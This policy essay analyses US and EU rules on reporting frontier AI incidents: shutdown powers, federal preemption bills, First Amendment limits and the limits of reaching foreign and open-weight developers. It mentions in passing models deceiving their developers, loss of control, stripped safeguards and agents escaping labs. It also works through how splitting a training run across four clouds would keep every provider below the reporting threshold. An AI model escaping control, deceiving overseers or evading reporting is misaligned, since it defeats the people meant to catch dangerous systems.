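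This history helps explain why Anthropic's draft depends so heavily on a judge. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. The AI Kill Switch Act has weaker checks, a report to Congress on each order and court review afterwards. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting an official stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

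#### Fewer reports

A developer has another reason not to file a report if it knows the authority could respond by shutting down its product. In the earlier example, with a one-in-two chance of discovery, reporting paid if the company's other losses from being caught exceeded $19 million. Suppose a report also brings a 5 percent chance of a shutdown that costs the company $1 billion. This adds $50 million to the expected cost of reporting, so those other losses would have to exceed $119 million for reporting to pay.

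That assumes a company that hides an incident avoids the risk of a shutdown, which it may not, as Cruise's loss of its permits showed. If officials were twice as likely to order a shutdown after discovering a hidden incident as after receiving a report, the expected cost of a shutdown after discovery would be $100 million. With a one-in-two chance of discovery, hiding the incident would carry an expected shutdown cost of $50 million, the same as reporting it, and the figure would return to $19 million.

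They don't cancel out for an incident with no outside victim, which had only a 28 percent chance of discovery in the earlier example. The figure for that incident rises from about $35 million to about $113 million. A power to stop models is therefore most likely to discourage reports of the incidents that officials are least likely to discover themselves.

The fines in the AI Kill Switch Act would encourage companies to report, since one that hid an incident for 100 days could owe up to $200 million. But reports would go to the same Secretary who can order a shutdown, and the bill offers companies little reward for candour, except that voluntary disclosure of a violation would be considered in setting a fine. Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would stop officials from using a report to punish the company that filed it but still let them act on it to prevent harm. If Congress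 passed both, it would have to decide whether a shutdown order counts as punishment or prevention, because developers' lawyers would want to know before filing a report.

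## Limits set by constitutions, borders and open models

Even if California raised its fines, widened its definition of a reportable incident and let Cal OES shut models down, Congress could override all of these changes with one clause. The First Amendment limits what any American government can make a company say. American and European laws are also hard to enforce against a developer on another continent or anyone running a downloaded copy of a model.

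### Washington against the states

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called *preemption*. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by naming a subject that states may not regulate. Courts can also set aside a state law that obstructs a federal one. A president acting alone cannot preempt state law, because an executive order instructs federal agencies and does not repeal state statutes.

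In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order threatened to withhold some broadband money from those states. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override the states' own.

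In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework arguing that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That is a reasonable argument for Congress to act, but without a federal statute it would probably not persuade a court to strike down a state law. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

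#### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of such a statute on 4 June 2026. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states for three years from having laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would still allow laws that apply to everyone, common-law claims such as negligence, and rules on how companies offer or use AI after deployment, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

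The draft would mainly displace the three state laws on frontier models. Trahan's office says it would also displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft has its own rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it leaves out the registers New York and Illinois have set up, so those would probably disappear without a replacement.

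Other laws would be harder to classify. A rule requiring a company to put a notice above its chatbot concerns deployment and would probably survive, but forbidding the chatbot from ever denying that it is a machine might require the developer to retrain the model. A court could call that regulating development.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it on 23 July. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model.

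The largest developers would also need a licensed *independent verification organisation*, a private body that judges whether their safeguards are good enough and can see unredacted records at any time. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this body must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Daily penalties for each violation could reach $1 million for breaking these rules and $10 million for defying an emergency order to suspend a model. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue.

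The bill's definition of a critical safety incident improves on California's in one important way, by including theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody has been hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the term.

Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. A state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing "new". The sponsors write in their summary that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but a judge would start with the text of the clause.

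More seriously, the clause protects more developers than the bill regulates. The federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the ban on state reporting rules covers anyone who builds an AI model. If a model trained with a tenth of that computation turned out to be dangerous, its developer would have no federal duty to report an incident, and no state could impose such a duty specifically on AI developers. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only another act of Congress could close the gap.

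LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on 3 January. On 19 November, three other House members announced a plan for another bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

On 7 December, California legislators introduced AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators with large developers and let Cal OES suspend a model's training, use or release. The Great American AI Act, still only a draft, could conflict with California's plans, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would displace the evaluators, because its list of forbidden subjects includes outside assessment, but the list doesn't include shutdown orders.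 California might therefore keep a power to stop models while depending on federal reports to know when to use it.

#### One rule or several

Supporters of a national rule mostly complain about cost. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin warned of falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Only three state laws cover frontier safety, and they use nearly the same definitions, so a company that can train a frontier model can afford to file the same report three times.

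A better argument for a federal office is that few officials can judge an account of a model deceiving its developer, and three small state offices will compete for them. A federal office could also compare incidents from every company and check them against classified intelligence. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan add that letting state attorneys general opt in would keep the states involved as enforcers.

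Part of the case for letting states regulate AI is that they acted and Congress did not. The federal bills borrow heavily from state laws. The FRONTIER Act's audit clause, for example, repeats Illinois's rule that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. From January, officials will also be able to compare New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day one. A single national rule would prevent that comparison. A mistake in national law is also hard to escape, as when Parliament put light cars under rules written for traction engines and no English county could exempt them.

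The Institute for Law & AI calls the Great American AI Act the best federal attempt so far but says Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wants narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. That seems right, and the Act should at least preempt state laws only on matters its federal duties cover.

SB 53 already offers a gentler solution than preemption by letting Cal OES accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is equivalent or stricter. The standard can be a guidance document, so Congress does not need to pass a law first. A company that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also violates SB 53, and Cal OES must withdraw its approval if the standard becomes too weak. This removes duplicate incident reports without leaving a gap in reporting. However, it does not remove duplicate frameworks or audits, and California decides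 when to use it, so it falls short of what companies asking for preemption want.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have it too. How closely a court examines a disclosure law depends on what the company must say and who will hear it.

Governments have the most freedom to compel disclosure when they require plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. A state can require a business to make a factual, uncontroversial statement about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and does not burden the business unduly. The statement "You are talking to an AI" fits this description closely.

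If the law instead makes a company express an opinion or take a position on a disputed subject, a court may apply *strict scrutiny*. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary, a test few laws pass.

Courts usually review duties to report confidentially to an agency less strictly, because the government is not using the company to address the public. Customers don't see the report, so it can't damage the company's reputation with them or crowd out what the company wanted to tell them. Businesses routinely send tax returns and safety data to officials. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission which shares it held, partly because the Commission was the only audience.

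#### What courts have decided

Four California cases show where the lines lie.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The attorney general then published the reports. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that these reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on contested political questions. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

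In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a month earlier, the Ninth Circuit found a reporting duty probably unconstitutional even though the public would not have seen the reports. A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The court objected that the duty made businesses give opinions about harmful speech and then plan to reduce children's exposure to it. It distinguished this duty from ordinary reports about how a company handles data. Litigation over the rest of the statute continued.

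*Kohls v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required satirical election videos made with AI to carry a notice in letters as large as the biggest text on screen. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked the requirement, observing that on some videos the notice would fill the screen and overwhelm the satire. He struck down the law in 2025. A smaller notice might have had a better chance, but the state would still have to justify requiring one on satire.

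The case closest to frontier AI is xAI's challenge to the law on training-data summaries, filed in December 2025. The company argues that the law compels speech and forces it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and there seems to be no final judgment yet. A federal bill would require similar disclosures under rules written by the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). If xAI wins on free speech grounds, that bill would be vulnerable to the same objection.

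#### What this means for warning duties

No court seems to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. Its incident-reporting requirement looks fairly safe from one, because the reports are confidential and mostly factual, and they concern what a machine did rather than what people should be allowed to say.

The published documents are more open to legal challenge. A developer that must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk is giving an opinion, and some developers regard the very idea of catastrophic risk from AI as contested. California could answer that the developer chooses its own thresholds and words, and that a model's ability to help with a bioweapon is a fact about a product. The outcome would depend largely on whether judges thought the summary was more like a safety data sheet or an essay. It is probably closer to a data sheet, but *X Corp.* gives developers some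 basis for arguing otherwise.

Trump's December order encourages First Amendment challenges by asking the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel disclosure. The same argument could be used against the federal FRONTIER Act, which also requires published frameworks and risk assessments, because the First Amendment binds Congress too.

A cautious legislature might respond by making everything confidential. The public would then lose the kind of access that allowed the Midas Project to compare OpenAI's published framework with its report on a new model.

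### Developers beyond reach

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there before selling a model. California's SB 53 doesn't mention location in its definition of a frontier developer either, but a California court can hear a case only against a company with enough connection to the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would normally be enough, but posting a free model on a website they can visit might not be.

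| Situation | EU AI Act | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company sells access locally | Applies; the company needs an EU representative | Apply if the model meets the threshold |
| Foreign company gives the weights away | Applies to models with systemic risk; smaller open models have lighter duties | May apply on paper, but a court may lack jurisdiction |
| A stranger adapts published weights | Applies as a rule only if this takes over a third of the original computation | Probably don't apply unless the stranger's own training passes 10^26 operations |
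| Developer uses the model only internally | Mostly doesn't apply, unless the use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there | Apply from the start of training |

The state laws cover internal use better than the EU's rules do, but are weaker on foreign sellers. Neither helps much with a foreign laboratory that doesn't share its model. If agents escaped from such a laboratory, American and European officials would probably learn of it from the victims.

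#### Fines against a company with no office

Even when a law applies, an authority may be unable to enforce it. Courts in one country generally refuse to collect penalties owed to another country's government. If the European Commission fined a developer with no office, staff or bank account in Europe, it would have nothing to seize. California would have the same problem collecting its much smaller fines.

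The remaining threat is exclusion from the market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected, and a day later the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The Chinese companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, so the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The request seems to have had some effect, and the authority could also have turned to Apple and Google, which have a presence in Italy. But anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights and run the model at home.

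This kind of pressure works best on companies that want local customers. It can backfire if excluding a developer leaves officials with no one to contact when its model causes problems.

#### Published weights

A warning duty loses most of its usefulness once a company publishes a model's weights. The company has no logs of what other people do with the model, so it may never discover an incident, and it can't recall the copies. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download.

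Users can also strip out a model's safeguards, including any habit of admitting that it is a machine, by training it a little further. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described a chatbot they had built on a Llama model, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Outsiders found out because the researchers published a paper, which people with worse intentions would not do.

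The FRONTIER Act gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which would require a new transparency report no later than the release. This timing is sensible because the developer loses control of the model once the weights are released.

It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model unless the Secretary decided otherwise. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind people who had already downloaded the weights and had no contact with the developer, and officials would not know who they were.

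Openness partly makes up for this, because anyone can test a published model and its dangers don't stay secret for as long as a closed model's can. Any of thousands of researchers may find a flaw that the developer missed or preferred not to mention. They can then warn the public, though no one can make every user install the fix.

### Proposals to extend the reach

#### Cloud providers

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The department does not appear to have finished the rule. SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters collect information on customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, but SB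 53 left out this requirement.

The attraction is that a cloud company in Virginia can't ignore an American regulator even if its customer in another country can. The provider sees only part of the picture, though. It knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but often not what they computed. A customer can also divide the work. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second reach 10^26 in about 116 days. If a developer rented 2,500 from each of four companies, each company would see

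2,500 × 10^15 × 116 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations

and none would have a run above the threshold to report. Training across four sites is slower and harder, but the technique keeps improving. A regulator could catch this by setting a lower threshold for cloud reports and adding them up, provided the customer used its real name each time.

The duty would not cover developers that own their data centres or rent from providers in countries without such a rule. It would also not cover most harmful uses of a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

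California's SB 27, introduced alongside AB 1, would put the duty on developers instead. According to Newsweek, they would have to publish monthly, independently verified figures on how much computing power went to research, to serving customers and to reducing risk. Officials would learn more from these figures than from a cloud bill, but only about companies under California's jurisdiction.

#### A common form

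The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, and countries can adopt it without changing their laws. If several countries did, a company could fill in one form for all their authorities, and the authorities could search one another's records for similar events.

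Jurisdictions can use the same reporting form and still require reports of different incidents. California's records would omit most thefts of model weights because nobody had been injured, while the EU's would include the serious ones. The totals would therefore make security at European laboratories look worse. The form is also voluntary, so the countries with the least to hide would probably use it most.

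#### Sharing between governments

SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments among the bodies with which Cal OES may share incident reports, so an official who read a report of an AI agent loose on European servers would have no clear authority to forward it to the European Commission. By contrast, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

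Microsoft has called for international cooperation and coordinated protocols for serious incidents, according to Newsweek. But a good incident report includes details of how a model got past its safeguards. Intelligence services would also want those details, so the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to send them to each other. Governments could still share a basic warning that covers which kind of system is affected, what to look for and whom to contact.

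Governments already have a similar agreement for nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing until the evening of the 28th, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive dust on their shoes. By the end of October a convention was in force that obliges its members to tell other countries at once about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. A government gains little by hiding a large release, because it knows its neighbours' instruments will probably detect it, but nobody has an instrument that could detect an AI agent copying itself inside a foreign laboratory.
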